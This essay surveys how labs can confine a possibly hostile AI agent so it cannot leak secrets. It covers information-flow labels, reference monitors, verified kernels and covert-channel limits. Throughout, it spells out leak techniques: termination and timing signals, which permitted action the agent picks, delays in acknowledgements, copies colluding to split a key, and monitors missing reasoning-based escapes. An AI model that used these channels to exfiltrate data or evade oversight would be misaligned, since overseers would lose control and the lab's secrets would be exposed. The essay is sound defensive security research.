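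The theorem assumes little about the model, which makes it useful to a lab that doesn't trust its agent. The proof represents the model only as a set of probabilities for its replies to each conversation, and those probabilities can be anything. The theorem also covers programs that ask a model for code and then run it. The code inherits the label of the conversation it came from, so if the model has read a secret, the results of any program it writes will still be labeled secret.

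Garby and colleagues conclude that, without endorsement, "even a fully compromised model's plan has no authority beyond the trusted tool library". The library's developer must still label the sources correctly and put checks at the sinks.

The condition about endorsement concerns integrity more than secrecy. A plan that endorses untrusted data can get a malicious payment request past a check for trusted data. Only two of 1,296 attempted attacks on the paper's agent succeeded, and both worked this way. A second theorem shows that endorsement can't turn a secret into public data, as long as confidentiality and integrity labels are independent. Declassification would, so a lab can't let a hostile agent write its own declassifications.

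### What the theorem leaves out

Garby and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover timing. It also assumes that all the data sources are inside the program, and in their tests the bank account and files were simulated. They acknowledge that a better model would describe a program's exchanges with real, external tools.

This simplification matters because the theorem compares only the final results of runs. Suppose an agent's program posts numbered progress notes on a real public website. After each note, it passes a secret number to a step that hangs if the secret equals the number just posted. The number on the last note to appear is therefore the secret. With 1,000 possible stopping points, one run could leak about ten bits. Under the theorem, this would be a run that never finished and so had no result for anyone to see.

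The model must also have no memory outside the conversation. If a model service stored a secret from one conversation and used it in another, the second conversation's label would be wrong. Dongol and Odersky and colleagues need similar assumptions. The theorem also doesn't protect secrets that the model learned in training, because it compares two runs of the same model. If a lab had trained the agent's model on team A's method file, the model would contain the method before the software had labelled anything.

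No one has tested a proof of this kind against an agent that is actually trying to leak, but one experiment comes fairly close. *Language-Based Agent Control* tested what happens if prompt injection always succeeds. Whenever a subagent read text containing an attack, its original task was deleted, leaving only the attacker's instructions. The experiment ran 735 such attacks on each of four models. Up to 42% succeeded without policies, depending on the model, and none succeeded with them. The attacks were fairly simple, though, and didn't include an agent that reveals a secret through prearranged choices.

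### A process that has read a secret may not send outside

A lab that doesn't know what its agent wants can adopt the rule that Costa and colleagues rejected. Let L be the set of people who may read everything that a process has read so far, and let R be the set of people who can see a sink. The process may use the sink only if

R ⊆ L.

This looks like the permitted-flow policy, but it applies to the decision to send as well as to the data sent. Once the planner has read the method file, it can't post even a question it prepared beforehand.

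Under this rule, once a process has read a secret, it sends nothing to anyone who isn't allowed to know that secret. Before then, neither the messages it sends nor its decision to read the secret can depend on what the secret is. Outsiders therefore see the same messages whatever the secret is, regardless of what the agent wants or how clever it is. The rule also stops the trick with progress notes, because the process that handles the secret can't post notes.

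The rule is Bell and LaPadula's ban on writing to a lower security level, with the process's own level rising as it reads more sensitive data. *Language-Based Agent Control* enforces it with LIO, an existing library for the programming language Haskell.

A lab applying the rule would have to define "send" broadly. A web search counts, because the site's owner can see the query. Costa and colleagues note that even a search of the public web can have visible effects, such as a change in a site's visitor statistics. Refusals also count if an outsider can see them, but Dongol's main results assume that a refused call has no effect the attacker can observe.

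The software also has to cut off sending early enough. Dongol proved a similar rule for prompt injection: if the software withdraws every tool that injected text could call when the agent first reads untrusted content, and never restores those tools, the text cannot add a leak. The proof covers injections that each trigger a single call, on a schedule fixed in advance. Three small examples show why the timing matters:

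- An agent that reads an untrusted email, then a secret, and only then gives up its sending tool can leak the secret just before giving up the tool.
- An agent that gives up the tool after the email but before the secret can still leak whatever it remembers from an earlier session.
- An agent that gives up the tool before reading the email can leak neither.

A hostile agent doesn't need an email to prompt it and may try to leak a secret as soon as it receives one. The software must therefore raise the process's label before delivering the secret file, and must treat the agent's saved memory as something the agent has read. When an agent requests several tools at once, the software must also put the requests in order, or the agent might send a message while the file is still loading.

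### The training run with two agents

A single agent investigating the diverging training run under this rule would lose the public tracker and the staff channel as soon as it opened the method file. But the rule applies to each process separately, so the lab can divide the work between two agents.

| | Outside agent | Inside agent |
|---|---|---|
| May read | The request, the public documentation, replies on the public tracker | Everything the outside agent may read, plus the experiment log and the method file |
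| May send to | The public tracker, the staff channel, team A's channel, the inside agent | Team A's channel |
| Context label | Everyone | Team A |

The outside agent searches the documentation, posts a question on the public tracker, and tells staff that the run is on hold. It passes what it finds to the inside agent. The inside agent compares this material with the log and the method file, and can open more of team A's files as it investigates. It then posts its diagnosis in team A's channel.

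Information moves only from the outside agent to the inside agent. This makes collusion much less useful, even if both agents run on the same model and both want to leak. They could agree on a code in advance, but the inside agent would have no way to send a coded message.

The outside agent mustn't learn when or whether the inside agent finishes. If the outside agent started the inside agent and waited for it, the length of the wait could carry a signal. If the outside agent received an answer it couldn't open, seeing the answer arrive would create the same problem. The lab could instead have separate software start the inside agent and deliver its diagnosis directly to team A.

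If all staff can see the status of training jobs, restarting the run can reveal something about a decision based on the method file. The inside agent could send a longer message by choosing among several restart times or harmless settings. Under the rule, it may restart the run only if nobody outside team A can see the restart. Otherwise, it has to recommend a restart to a member of team A.

The arrangement also blocks some useful questions. Suppose the inside agent discovers that the secret method may conflict with an undocumented feature of the training software. It can't ask the software's developers, or get the outside agent to ask, because the question depends on the secret. The outside agent can reduce the problem by collecting plenty of documentation at the start, but it can't anticipate everything. A member of team A would have to decide whether the question is safe to ask.

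A hostile inside agent that could only answer yes or no could still leak a secret over a series of answers. Limiting the form of an answer also doesn't ensure that it's true. *APPA* (2026), which describes another information flow system for agents, warns that a malicious subagent can still choose a false value from those allowed.

### A planner that never sees the secret

In TACIT, the planner writes programs that handle secrets, but it sees only the programs and their public results. The software puts each secret in a wrapper, and the planner may apply a function to the contents only if the function has no side effects, meaning it can't write a file, contact a website or print to the planner's conversation. The function's result stays in a wrapper too. A compiler checks each program before it runs and rejects any that break these rules.

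For the training run, the planner would write a program that passes the wrapped log and method file to a second model and asks it for the cause. The second model has no tools, and its answer comes back wrapped. If the planner prints the answer, a member of team A sees the text on their screen, while the planner sees only a row of asterisks. The planner can keep using the public tracker because it has never read a secret.

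Odersky and colleagues tested this on a software project with a folder of secrets. In 11 of the tasks, the user asked for the secrets outright or invented a reason to need them. Without the wrappers, MiniMax M2.5 revealed secrets in eight of these tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in two. With the wrappers, neither model revealed any in these tasks or in 120 prompt injection tests. A model that readily reveals secrets when asked is a reasonable substitute for one that wants to leak, but not for one that looks for weaknesses in the compiler.

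TACIT doesn't cover leaks through timing or termination, so a planner could write a function that hangs when a secret bit is 1 and learn the bit from whether the program finishes. The planner can't use the contents of secret files to decide which file to open next, so TACIT is better suited to jobs whose steps are clear in advance, such as summarising a set of secret reports. An investigation whose next step depends on what it finds would be easier with an inside agent.

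Odersky and colleagues describe the second model as trusted because it reads the secrets in plain text. A lab might not need to trust the model's intentions very far. As long as the model runs on the lab's own machines, has no tools and keeps no memory between requests, it has no direct way to send a secret out. It could still give team A a false diagnosis, which confidentiality labels would not prevent.

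## What has to be trusted for the labels to work?

A hostile inside agent can't post the method file on the public tracker as long as the software that checks its requests works correctly and the agent can't bypass it. If the agent finds a way to open a network connection that the software doesn't check, the label on the file won't stop the agent from sending it out.

Security engineers call the component that checks every action a reference monitor. James Anderson set out three requirements for one in a 1972 study for the US Air Force. The monitor must check every action the untrusted program tries to take before it happens. The program must not be able to alter the monitor or its rules. The monitor must be small enough for people to verify completely.

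Checking every action is hard because commands that seem harmless can leak data. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* gives the example of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which asked a person to approve many commands that could contact unknown servers but let `ping` run without approval. `ping` tests whether a server is reachable, but it also looks up the server's address by name, so hidden instructions could make the agent leak a secret by putting it in that name.

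The same paper treats the model as a possible attacker of the monitor. The monitor has to cope with anything the model sends it, just as an operating system's kernel, the core program that controls memory, files and devices, has to cope with any request from a hostile program.

The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software whose failure would break the guarantee. For an agent with labels, it includes the operating system, the sandbox around the agent, the monitor, the policy, the labels and the code that propagates them, but not the model. Its size matters because every extra line of code may contain a flaw.

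*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) states as a theorem that nothing a model writes can trigger a forbidden action if the monitor is deterministic, is correctly built and checks everything. This is nearly true by definition, so the hard part is building such a monitor. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) verifies the containment software against every output a model could produce, though only for rules the software can enforce at the boundary the paper models.

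### Four places to check labels

A lab can put the check in the agent's own program, at a gateway to its tools, in the operating system, or where the lab's network connects to outside networks.

| Where the check runs | What it sees | What it misses | What it must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's program | Each message, variable and tool request | What a tool does once it has started | The program, the tools and the operating system |
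| Gateway to the tools | Each tool call and its result | How the model combined its sources, and anything done without a tool call | The gateway, the tools and the set-up that forces calls through it |
| Operating system | Files, programs and connections, including those a script opens | Which sentence in a file is secret, and what happens on other machines | The kernel and the software that tracks labels |
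| Network boundary | Everything that leaves | Where the data came from, and what encrypted traffic contains | The boundary device and the absence of any other way out |

FIDES and most other designs for agents work inside the agent's program. That program tracks which variables a quarantined model has read, so it can label a single answer precisely. But it relies on its tools, which in Microsoft's description carry labels from their arguments to their results.

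A shell, the tool that runs any command on a computer, is hard to handle under this arrangement. Suppose the agent writes a script that reads the method file and posts it online, then asks to run it. The agent's program receives only a request to run a file with a harmless name. The program could treat every shell command as if it read every file and contacted the whole internet. That would be safe, but the program would then have to refuse nearly all shell commands.

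*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such checks miss. The researchers took 38 rules from real coding projects, such as running the tests before committing code, and made 114 recordings of an agent breaking them. Some violations were direct, while others happened inside a script or behind a harmless-looking command. Three systems that check tool calls, including a version of FIDES, detected 34–40% of the violations and almost none of the hidden ones. The paper's own system, which tracks labels in the Linux kernel, detected 77%. These figures aren't leak rates, because many of the rules concern working habits rather than secrets, but a leak inside a script would be just as hard to detect from outside the script.

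### Labelling tools at a gateway

*Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026), a master's thesis at Brown University, describes a gateway called SAMOS. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting language models to other software. SAMOS routes every MCP call through one program, so a lab can add it without changing the agent.

SAMOS labels tools rather than data. A developer or administrator marks what each tool reads, and what it writes to, as high or low confidentiality. The gateway also keeps a label for the session and updates it after each call.

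The thesis applies this to a known attack on a tool for GitHub, a site where programmers share code. In the attack, a public bug report contains instructions for the agent to collect information from the user's private projects and publish it. SAMOS stops the agent when it tries to open a private project after reading the public report.

SAMOS intervenes at an odd point. It in effect treats public data as untrusted, so an agent that has read public data cannot then read a secret. Under the rules for a context label, the agent may read the secret but can no longer write to public sinks afterward. In the training run, an agent that had read the public documentation could no longer open the method file, so the lab would need separate sessions for the two.

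Labelling a tool also fails when it can read both public and private files. Ntousakis suggests having the tool report the label of whatever it returns, or splitting it into a public tool and a private one. In either case, SAMOS assumes the tools behave correctly and don't leak.

### Labels in the operating system

Two research systems from the mid-2000s put labels in the operating system, so that a program couldn't escape them by starting another program. HiStar was a new kernel that labeled every object, including running programs, pieces of memory and network devices. The kernel compared labels whenever a program read or wrote an object. A label consisted of categories, one for each kind of secret, and only an owner of a category could release data in it. If team A owned a category for its method file, an agent would have to add that category to its own label before reading the file, and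 the kernel would then block the agent from the public network.

Flume brought similar labels to ordinary Linux. A confined program opened files and connections through a separate monitor, which compared the sets of tags on each side. Existing programs could run this way, but the whole Linux kernel became part of the trusted computing base. Both systems required a program to request a label change instead of raising its label automatically, because an automatic change can itself leak information, as in Fenton's three-step program. Neither system came into general use.

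Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, apply labels to coding agents that use a shell on Linux. Tether handles each command as follows:

1. It runs the command in a disposable layer over the file system and records the command's system calls, which are its requests to the kernel.
2. It translates these into simple actions, such as "copy this file" or "upload this file to that site".
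3. A policy engine checks the actions against the labels and updates the labels.
4. If every action passes, Tether keeps the changes. Otherwise it throws them away.

A local proxy holds each outgoing network request until the policy engine decides whether to allow it. In the paper's example, an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a sensitive inventory over it, and uploads it again with the same command. Tether allows the first upload and blocks the second. To be cautious, Tether assumes that if a script reads one file and then writes another, data moved between them.

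Sistla and colleagues wrote the policy engine in Lean. They proved that under their policy no sequence of allowed actions, however long, brings data marked secret into the agent's context or sends it to an outside server. A language model wrote the proofs, and Lean checked them.

But the proofs start from the translated actions, and nobody has proved that the translation is correct. Sistla and colleagues tested it with randomly generated chains of file operations, and then with an agent told to get past Tether. Over three versions, the agent's success rate fell from 40% to zero. One early gap involved hard links, which give a file a second name. The agent was Gemini 3.8 Flash, which was much weaker than the strongest models of late 2026. The same model also served as a separate checker that discarded any action outside the part of the system Tether covers.

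On recorded runs from two collections of coding tasks, Tether blocked all 344 attacks within its scope and wrongly stopped 4.7% of 1,590 harmless runs. It would probably do less well on new tasks, because Sistla and colleagues refined the policy on runs from the same collections. The figures also exclude background programs and databases, which Tether can block but can't yet follow in detail.

Tether has a large trusted computing base: the Linux kernel, the recording software, the file-system layer, the proxy, the translation code, and Lean's own checker, compiler and runtime. Attacks on the kernel and escapes from the sandbox are out of scope, though these are the attacks a lab would fear from a capable agent.

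### A single way out

*AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a design from Tencent, gives the agent no direct network access. The agent can only ask a gateway to perform specific operations, such as uploading a named file. The gateway keeps the passwords and keys, so the agent can use other systems without holding credentials it could leak. The design is a proposal without test results, and it assumes that the isolation hardware, the kernel and the people who set the policy are trustworthy.

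A network boundary can't detect on its own that an ordinary-looking question encodes the method file. It needs either a label from software further in or a cruder rule, such as letting the inside agent's machine connect only to team A's channel. That rule can be enforced without interpreting the messages. The lab gives up fine-grained labels but has much less to trust.

### What the seL4 proof covers

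The best evidence that people can verify a real monitor is seL4, a microkernel (a kernel reduced to essentials such as memory, scheduling and messages between programs). Murray, Matichuk and colleagues (2013) proved in *seL4* that the kernel controls information flow between partitions, the separate compartments in which programs run. Their machine-checked proof applies to the actual 8,830 lines of C code and assumes that all the programs are malicious, work together and know the kernel's code.

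The proof considers two states of the machine that look identical to partition P but differ elsewhere. It shows that after the kernel takes one step from each, the resulting states still look identical to P, unless the original states differed in the scheduler or in a running partition that has permission to send to P. Applying this result to each successive step shows that a partition without a permitted route to P can't affect what P sees. A lab could put the outside agent and the inside agent in two partitions with a one-way channel between them.

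The work also exposed leaks that surprised people who knew the kernel well. For instance, seL4 deletes an object when the last reference to it disappears, so a program in one partition might detect whether another partition still held a reference. Murray and colleagues closed this leak by requiring a spare copy of every reference between partitions, stored where no program can delete it.

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what must still be trusted, including the hardware, about 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors, and about 1,200 lines that start the kernel. The 2013 proof assumed that the compiler's output was correct, but automatic tools have since verified that output on some processors. The proof doesn't cover timing. Ge (2018), in *Time Protection*, added experimental defences against timing leaks, but Liang (2025), in *Refining seL4's Accounting of Touched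 Addresses for Time Protection*, was still working on part of what is needed to verify them.

The proof also assumes that devices which access memory directly are absent or well behaved. The chips that run large AI models normally access memory this way, so a lab couldn't rely on the proof just by running its model servers on seL4. It could more plausibly run the monitor on seL4 and the model on another machine.

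### Data with the wrong label

Even a perfect monitor can only enforce the labels it receives. Suppose a member of team A pastes two lines of the method file into the experiment log to explain a setting. The log is still labeled "all staff", so the monitor lets the agent quote those lines in the staff channel, even though no software has failed.

Data may also start without a label. Tether assigns its starting labels by matching file names, so a policy can mark every file ending in `id_rsa`, a common name for a private key, as secret. Once Tether is running, the label follows copies of the key. But if someone saved a copy as `backup.txt` beforehand, that copy gets the default label. A strict default would protect it, but it would also treat thousands of ordinary files as secret until somebody labels them.

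The agent shouldn't be able to fix this problem by changing the labels itself. ActPlane lets agents write some of their own rules, because they often know which files a task involves. The kernel rejects any rule that would weaken one the agent inherited, so an agent can only tighten its own confinement. The agent still can't be relied on to report an unlabelled secret.

### Can the models break the monitor?

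The strongest objection is that the monitor is software, and the models of 2026 are good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests. On 1 December, the UK AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had compromised its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, with safeguards off and no active defenders. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in tests on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 17%, although neither solved any in the top "Elite" class.

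Anthropic's incidents are weaker evidence about monitors than they might seem, because a misconfiguration had left the test environments connected to the internet, and Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents. An incident at OpenAI is closer to the worry, because its agents got past network restrictions through a shared service meant for fetching software packages. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* blames incomplete checking and argues that the incident doesn't show that containment is hopeless. That is fair, but a capable agent may find an unchecked route before the lab does.

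Anthropic also found that one of its monitors that evaluates a model's written reasoning would have missed the most serious of its four incidents, because the reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. A label check doesn't use the reasoning, so an agent would have to find a flaw in the check or a way around it.

Labs can make such flaws rarer with small verified kernels. A valid proof holds against any attacker as long as its assumptions are true, and it shows which assumptions the lab should examine. But the original proof that seL4's code matches its specification took about 25 person-years, and the information-flow work took another 51 person-months. The verified configuration also forbids programs to create or remove channels between partitions while the system runs. AI may reduce the work of writing proofs, as Tether's did, and a lab needn't trust the model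 that writes a proof if a reliable checker accepts it. People still have to check that the theorem expresses the property they intended.

Separate hardware also helps because an agent that takes over the kernel of its own machine hasn't yet taken over a monitor running on another. But the monitor then can't reliably tell which files the agent's programs read, because a compromised kernel could report anything. So it has to give everything from the agent's machine the label of the most secret data that machine can reach.

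Physical isolation requires the least trust in software. The inside agent's machine would have no connection to the public network, and a member of team A would carry out any result that others need. The lab would have to copy in the documentation and software packages beforehand, and an investigation would stall whenever something was missing. Adding a shared package service to avoid those delays would make that service part of the trusted computing base.

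## How much can leak through channels that carry no label?

A shared package service can leak secrets even if it works as designed. Suppose an agent inside the lab may download any of a thousand harmless packages, and an accomplice outside can see the download counts. The agent can download one package to signal a 1 and another to signal a 0. A monitor that checks only the labels on outgoing data would find nothing wrong, because neither request contains anything secret.

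### The confinement problem

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) imagined a customer who runs someone else's program on private data. The program's owner may have built it to send the data back to them. The confinement problem is how to run such a program so that it can't pass the data to anyone but the customer. A lab that gives team A's method file to an agent is in the customer's position. Lampson pointed out that when a program does its job badly, its wrong outputs are evidence of the failure, but a leak usually leaves no sign.

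Some of Lampson's examples are obvious, such as a program that writes the data into a file its owner can open. Others are harder to block. The owner has to receive a copy of the bill for the service, so the program can encode data in the amount. A program can also switch between heavy computing and heavy disk use, and another program on the same machine can detect the switch from changes in its own speed. Lampson called this last kind a covert channel, because nobody intended the load on a computer to carry messages. Later writers use the term more broadly, for any signalling that breaks the security policy.

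Total isolation, in which the confined program calls no other program, would solve the problem, but Lampson thought it impractical. Alternatively, the customer could determine everything the program puts into its bill or its use of the machine. The operating system would enforce this, if necessary by slowing the program down or adding pointless disk reads. Because that could use a lot of computing resources, Lampson suggested limiting how much the channels can carry, which would use fewer, for customers who can accept some leakage.

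### Four ways to signal

A storage channel passes information through something that one program can change and another can check. *Multics Technical Bulletin 696*, written for an early time-sharing system, gives an example. A program with access to secrets either fills the last free space on a shared disk or leaves it empty, and a program without access learns one bit by trying to store something there.

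A timing channel carries information through when something happens. An agent could answer a routine message after one minute to signal a 0 and after two minutes to signal a 1. A termination channel carries information through whether a job finishes. For example, an agent could deliberately get stuck if a secret bit is 1. A choice-of-action channel carries information through which permitted action the agent takes, such as which package it downloads.

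These channels call for different defences. Cock, Ge and colleagues note that designers can prove a good kernel free of storage channels. The researchers had to measure timing channels instead, and collected 2,000 hours of observations of two of them on the seL4 kernel. A kernel can do little about leaks through an agent's choice of actions, because choosing actions is the agent's job.

### Capacity

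Engineers measure a channel by its capacity, the highest rate at which it can carry information reliably. Let X be the signal the agent sends and Y what the accomplice observes. The mutual information between them is

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

where H(X) is the accomplice's uncertainty about the signal beforehand, in bits, and H(X | Y) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If every use of the channel takes the same time, then

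capacity = (maximum of I(X; Y)) × (uses per second).

The maximum is over all choices of how often the agent sends each signal. If some signals take longer than others, the agent can leak data faster by favouring the quick ones. *Covert Channels* (Moskowitz and Kang, 1994) explains that the quantity to maximise is then the mutual information divided by the average time per use of the channel.

An agent that freely chooses among 16 permitted actions, or among 16 prepared questions, can leak at most log₂ 16 = 4 bits per choice, so leaking a 256-bit key takes at least 64 choices. An agent that takes one visible action a minute could leak the key in about an hour while appearing to do ordinary work.

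Noise slows a channel without closing it. Suppose an agent sends ones and zeros and the accomplice misreads one signal in ten, at random. The capacity falls from 1 bit per signal to about 0.53, so sending the key takes at least about 480 signals instead of 256. Lampson noted that a suitable code can get a message through as long as the program has some effect on the system, however small.

Zero channel capacity is close to the noninterference standard, under which secrets change nothing an outsider can see. Millen (1987) connected the two by reasoning that if an observer can deduce anything about another user's inputs, some information has flowed.

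But capacity is a long-run average, so it can be misleading for short secrets. Moskowitz and Kang describe a channel that sends its first bit in one tick, its second in two ticks, its third in four, and so on. Its capacity is zero because its average rate falls towards zero, yet it sends four bits without error in the first 15 ticks. For such cases, they propose a "small message criterion" that accounts for how long a message is and how accurately it arrives. A lab protecting a password should limit the total number of bits that can leak while the password is valid.

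### What rate is acceptable?

The US Department of Defense (1985) set out rough limits in the Orange Book, its criteria for judging whether a computer system was secure. Its chapter *A Guideline on Covert Channels* calls a rate above 100 bits per second "high", because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed. It lists channels below 1 bit per second as acceptable in most settings, mainly because removing them could be very costly. It also recommends that, where possible, a system be able to record the use of any channel that might exceed one bit in ten seconds.

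The table shows how long two secrets would take to leak at these rates, and at a much lower rate proposed later. The note is 4 kilobytes, or about 700 words of plain text, which could be enough to describe a training method.

| Rate (bits per second) | 256-bit key | 4-kilobyte note |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 seconds | 5 minutes |
| 1 | 4 minutes | 9 hours |
| 0.1 | 43 minutes | 4 days |
| 0.002 | 36 hours | 6 months |

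All of these rates are far too slow for copying a large model's weights, but a rate that is tolerable for a large collection of documents can be disastrous for a key. Gligor (1993) gives two examples in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, a US government guide. In the first, a system holds 10,000 satellite images and has a covert channel of 10,000 bits per second. In an hour, the channel would leak about 18 images, less than 0.2% of the collection, and the lab's auditors would have a good chance of noticing. In the second, a system creates 64-bit keys that are valid for eight hours. A channel of only 0.1 bits per second would leak a key in under 11 minutes, so Gligor suggests a limit of 0.002 bits per second. Gligor also admits that no specific policy justified the Orange Book's numbers.

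A lab can use the same reasoning to set its own limits. If it replaces a 256-bit credential every 30 days, the agent must leak fewer than 256 bits in that time, or about 8.5 bits a day. Two free choices a day, each among 16 actions, would use nearly all of that. Replacing the credential every day would raise the daily allowance to just under 256 bits. But a lab can't keep replacing a training method, so even a very slow leak may eventually reveal it.

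Limits also have to cover all the agents together. Gligor notes that the bandwidths of parallel channels add up, although the Orange Book didn't require anyone to add them. Suppose each copy of an agent may publish one of four status codes a day, which carries two bits. One copy would need 128 days to leak a 256-bit key. If 128 copies all know the key and have agreed which part each will send, they can leak it in a day.

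Records of the agents' actions are of limited use. A hostile program can encrypt a secret before leaking it, so auditors couldn't tell from the record what had leaked. Gligor adds that auditors often can't distinguish a signal from innocent activity. If they do detect one, the lab can replace a stolen key, but it can't make a leaked training method secret again.

### Slowing the channels down

A lab can reduce timing leaks by releasing messages on a fixed schedule. If one message leaves every hour, whether or not the agent has anything to report, its timing reveals nothing. However, a message that is ready at a random moment waits half an hour on average, and the software has to send dummy messages in the empty slots. An observer may be unable to tell a dummy from a real message on an encrypted connection, but anyone can on a public issue tracker.

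Padding does the same for message length. A message of 1 to 1,000 characters can convey almost ten bits through its length alone, but if the software pads every message to 1,000 characters, the length conveys nothing. The padding wastes storage and network traffic. Zhao and colleagues include padding and pacing in the gateway of their untested AgenticOS design, which also gives agents computing time in predictable slices.

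Fixed output formats reduce the choices left to the agent. Lampson estimated that a suitably restricted bill could carry only a few bits or tens of bits. A status form with four possible answers carries at most two bits, regardless of the agent's ability. However, the form can't describe a fault that nobody anticipated. If the software also allows only one form a day, at a fixed time, the agent can leak at most two bits a day through it.

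Adding noise often slows the system less. Gligor describes "fuzzy time", which randomises the relation between real time and the clock that programs see. It reduced performance by 5–6% on one computer of the period. Adding spurious programs that disturb the channel can cut a typical channel's capacity by up to about 75%, but even with that reduction, a key that took an hour to leak would still leak in about four hours.

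### Acknowledgements and the NRL Pump

Two agents with different access need a way to pass messages, and even a one-way connection between them can leak. When the outside agent sends documentation to the inside agent, it needs confirmation that the material arrived so it can tell whether to send it again. The inside agent can encode a secret in how long it takes to confirm.

Kang and Moskowitz (1993), in *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication*, calculated how fast such a channel could be. Suppose the inside agent confirms after a delay of τ to signal a 0 and 2τ to signal a 1. The number of different messages it can send in time k is then

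N(k) = N(k − τ) + N(k − 2τ)

because every message begins with either a short delay or a long one. This is the rule behind the Fibonacci numbers, and it gives a capacity of

log₂((1 + √5) / 2) / τ ≈ 0.69 / τ.

Using more delays (3τ, 4τ and so on) raises the capacity towards 1/τ. If the shortest possible delay is a hundredth of a second, the inside agent can leak nearly 100 bits per second through confirmations alone.

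Kang and Moskowitz addressed this at the US Naval Research Laboratory (NRL) with the Pump, a trusted device placed between the two sides. It stores each incoming message in a buffer and sends the confirmation itself. Normally, the confirmation shows only that the buffer had room. A hostile inside agent can get around this by leaving its messages uncollected until the buffer fills. The Pump then can't accept another message until the agent removes one, so the agent controls the timing of confirmations again. To counter this, the Pump adds random delays to its confirmations.

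The lab could instead slow all confirmations to a rate acceptable under the Orange Book, but that would delay honest agents all the time. With the Pump, their average delay stays about the same unless someone tries to use the channel. *Directed information and the NRL network pump* (Gorantla, Kadloor and colleagues, 2010), which Kang and Moskowitz co-wrote, calls the Pump a standard for dealing with this kind of leak. The Pump reduces the leak to a known level but doesn't remove it.

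### Predicting when messages will be ready

A fixed schedule is awkward for an agent whose work is irregular. *Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels* (Askarov, Zhang and Myers, 2010) introduced a way to adapt the schedule while still limiting the leak. Software between the agent and the outside world predicts when messages will be ready and releases them only at the predicted times. The timing reveals little as long as the predictions hold (Zhang, Askarov and Myers, *Predictive Mitigation of Timing Channels for Interactive Systems*). If a message isn't ready in time, the software makes a new schedule, and an observer learns something from the change.

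In a simple version, the software begins with one slot a minute and doubles the length of the slots after every miss. The missed slots last 1, 2, 4, 8 minutes and so on, so in T minutes there can be at most log₂(T + 1) misses. For each possible miss, an observer can distinguish at most T + 1 cases, which are the minute in which it happened and the case where it never happened. The total leak through timing is therefore at most

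(log₂(T + 1))² bits.

Over 30 days, this comes to about 237 bits, though the exact maximum is somewhat lower because the later slots are longer and leave fewer possibilities. An agent that could freely choose each minute whether to send a message could leak 43,200 bits in the same time. The reduction is large, but 237 bits is still nearly a whole 256-bit key.

The scheme delays slow or irregular work. After ten misses, the agent can send a message only once every 17 hours. Askarov and colleagues show that such schemes can meet any chosen limit on the leak, but a stricter limit reduces performance more. The limit covers only timing, so the agent may still signal through a message's content or destination.

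### What a website can learn from an agent's choices

An agent can reveal private information through its choices even if it isn't trying to. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Liang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a website can infer from the links an agent follows. The attacker places a reference link on a page the agent is likely to read. The link leads to the attacker's site, which offers several links on different topics. The agent follows the one that suits its task, and the site then offers narrower topics.

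In one example, a user privately asks why influenza can be more severe than COVID-19 in children. The agent chooses "Biological Mechanisms" over "Clinical Outcomes", then "Immune Response" over "Pathogenesis". The attacker never sees the question, but each choice reveals more of it. When the site offered four distinct topics, the attacker identified the right one from the agent's choice 94% of the time. Timing signals worked only 59% of the time.

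Liang and colleagues tested four agents, each with three models, on 500 questions from the website StackExchange and 378 turns of conversation written for 26 fictional users. They scored the results with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls if the attacker misses real facts or adds false ones. The attack averaged 0.89 for the concepts in the StackExchange questions and 0.80 for the users' profiles. It needed only about six rounds of links per question. When the researchers replaced one agent's choices with random ones, the attack's score against that agent on the StackExchange questions fell from 0.81 to 0.10, which shows that the choices carried the information.

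Four existing defences, including FIDES, lowered the scores by at most 0.03. FIDES may have helped so little partly because it treats a user's request as public by default, and here the request was the secret. A lab could label the request secret and forbid any visible action that depends on it. The software would then refuse every visit to an outside website, which would stop the leak but also most of the research.

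The attack recovers topics rather than exact text, and it scored lower on technology questions, at 0.63. Nobody tried to steal a key this way. But the agents in the study were honest. A hostile agent could agree on a code with the website beforehand, so it wouldn't have to wait for a link that happened to match its task.

Liang and colleagues also propose a defence. The software first downloads everything a page links to, whatever the agent is working on, and the agent then chooses among the local copies. If the agent needs more pages, the software mixes its requests with unrelated ones and sends them all in random order. This reduced both scores to 0.39 but required more than four times as many page downloads. The attacker still recovered 91% of the concepts in the StackExchange questions, but mixed with many wrong guesses. The first step gives a hostile agent no choice over what is downloaded.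 The second is weaker because the agent still picks some of the pages and can repeat a signal until the attacker can distinguish it from the unrelated requests.

### A budget for hidden bits

*An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, May 2026) proposes giving each destination a budget for hidden information. Metere works at Enclawed, which builds a product of this kind. The design assumes that the agent is already trying to leak, and sends every outgoing text message through a single checkpoint.

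The checkpoint first rewrites the message to remove likely hiding places, such as invisible characters and unusual spacing. It also estimates how many hidden bits the message could carry and charges them to the destination's account. The account refills at a fixed rate. When it is empty, the checkpoint delays or cancels further suspicious messages. If the account holds at most B bits and refills at r bits a day, the charges over t days can't exceed

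B + r × t.

With B = 16 and r = 8, a 256-bit key would take 30 days to leak. This guarantee depends on the accuracy of the estimates. If the checkpoint counts zero bits for a message that carries four hidden bits, the agent can send an unlimited number of such messages. Each destination also has its own budget, so an accomplice who can watch ten destinations can collect ten times as much.

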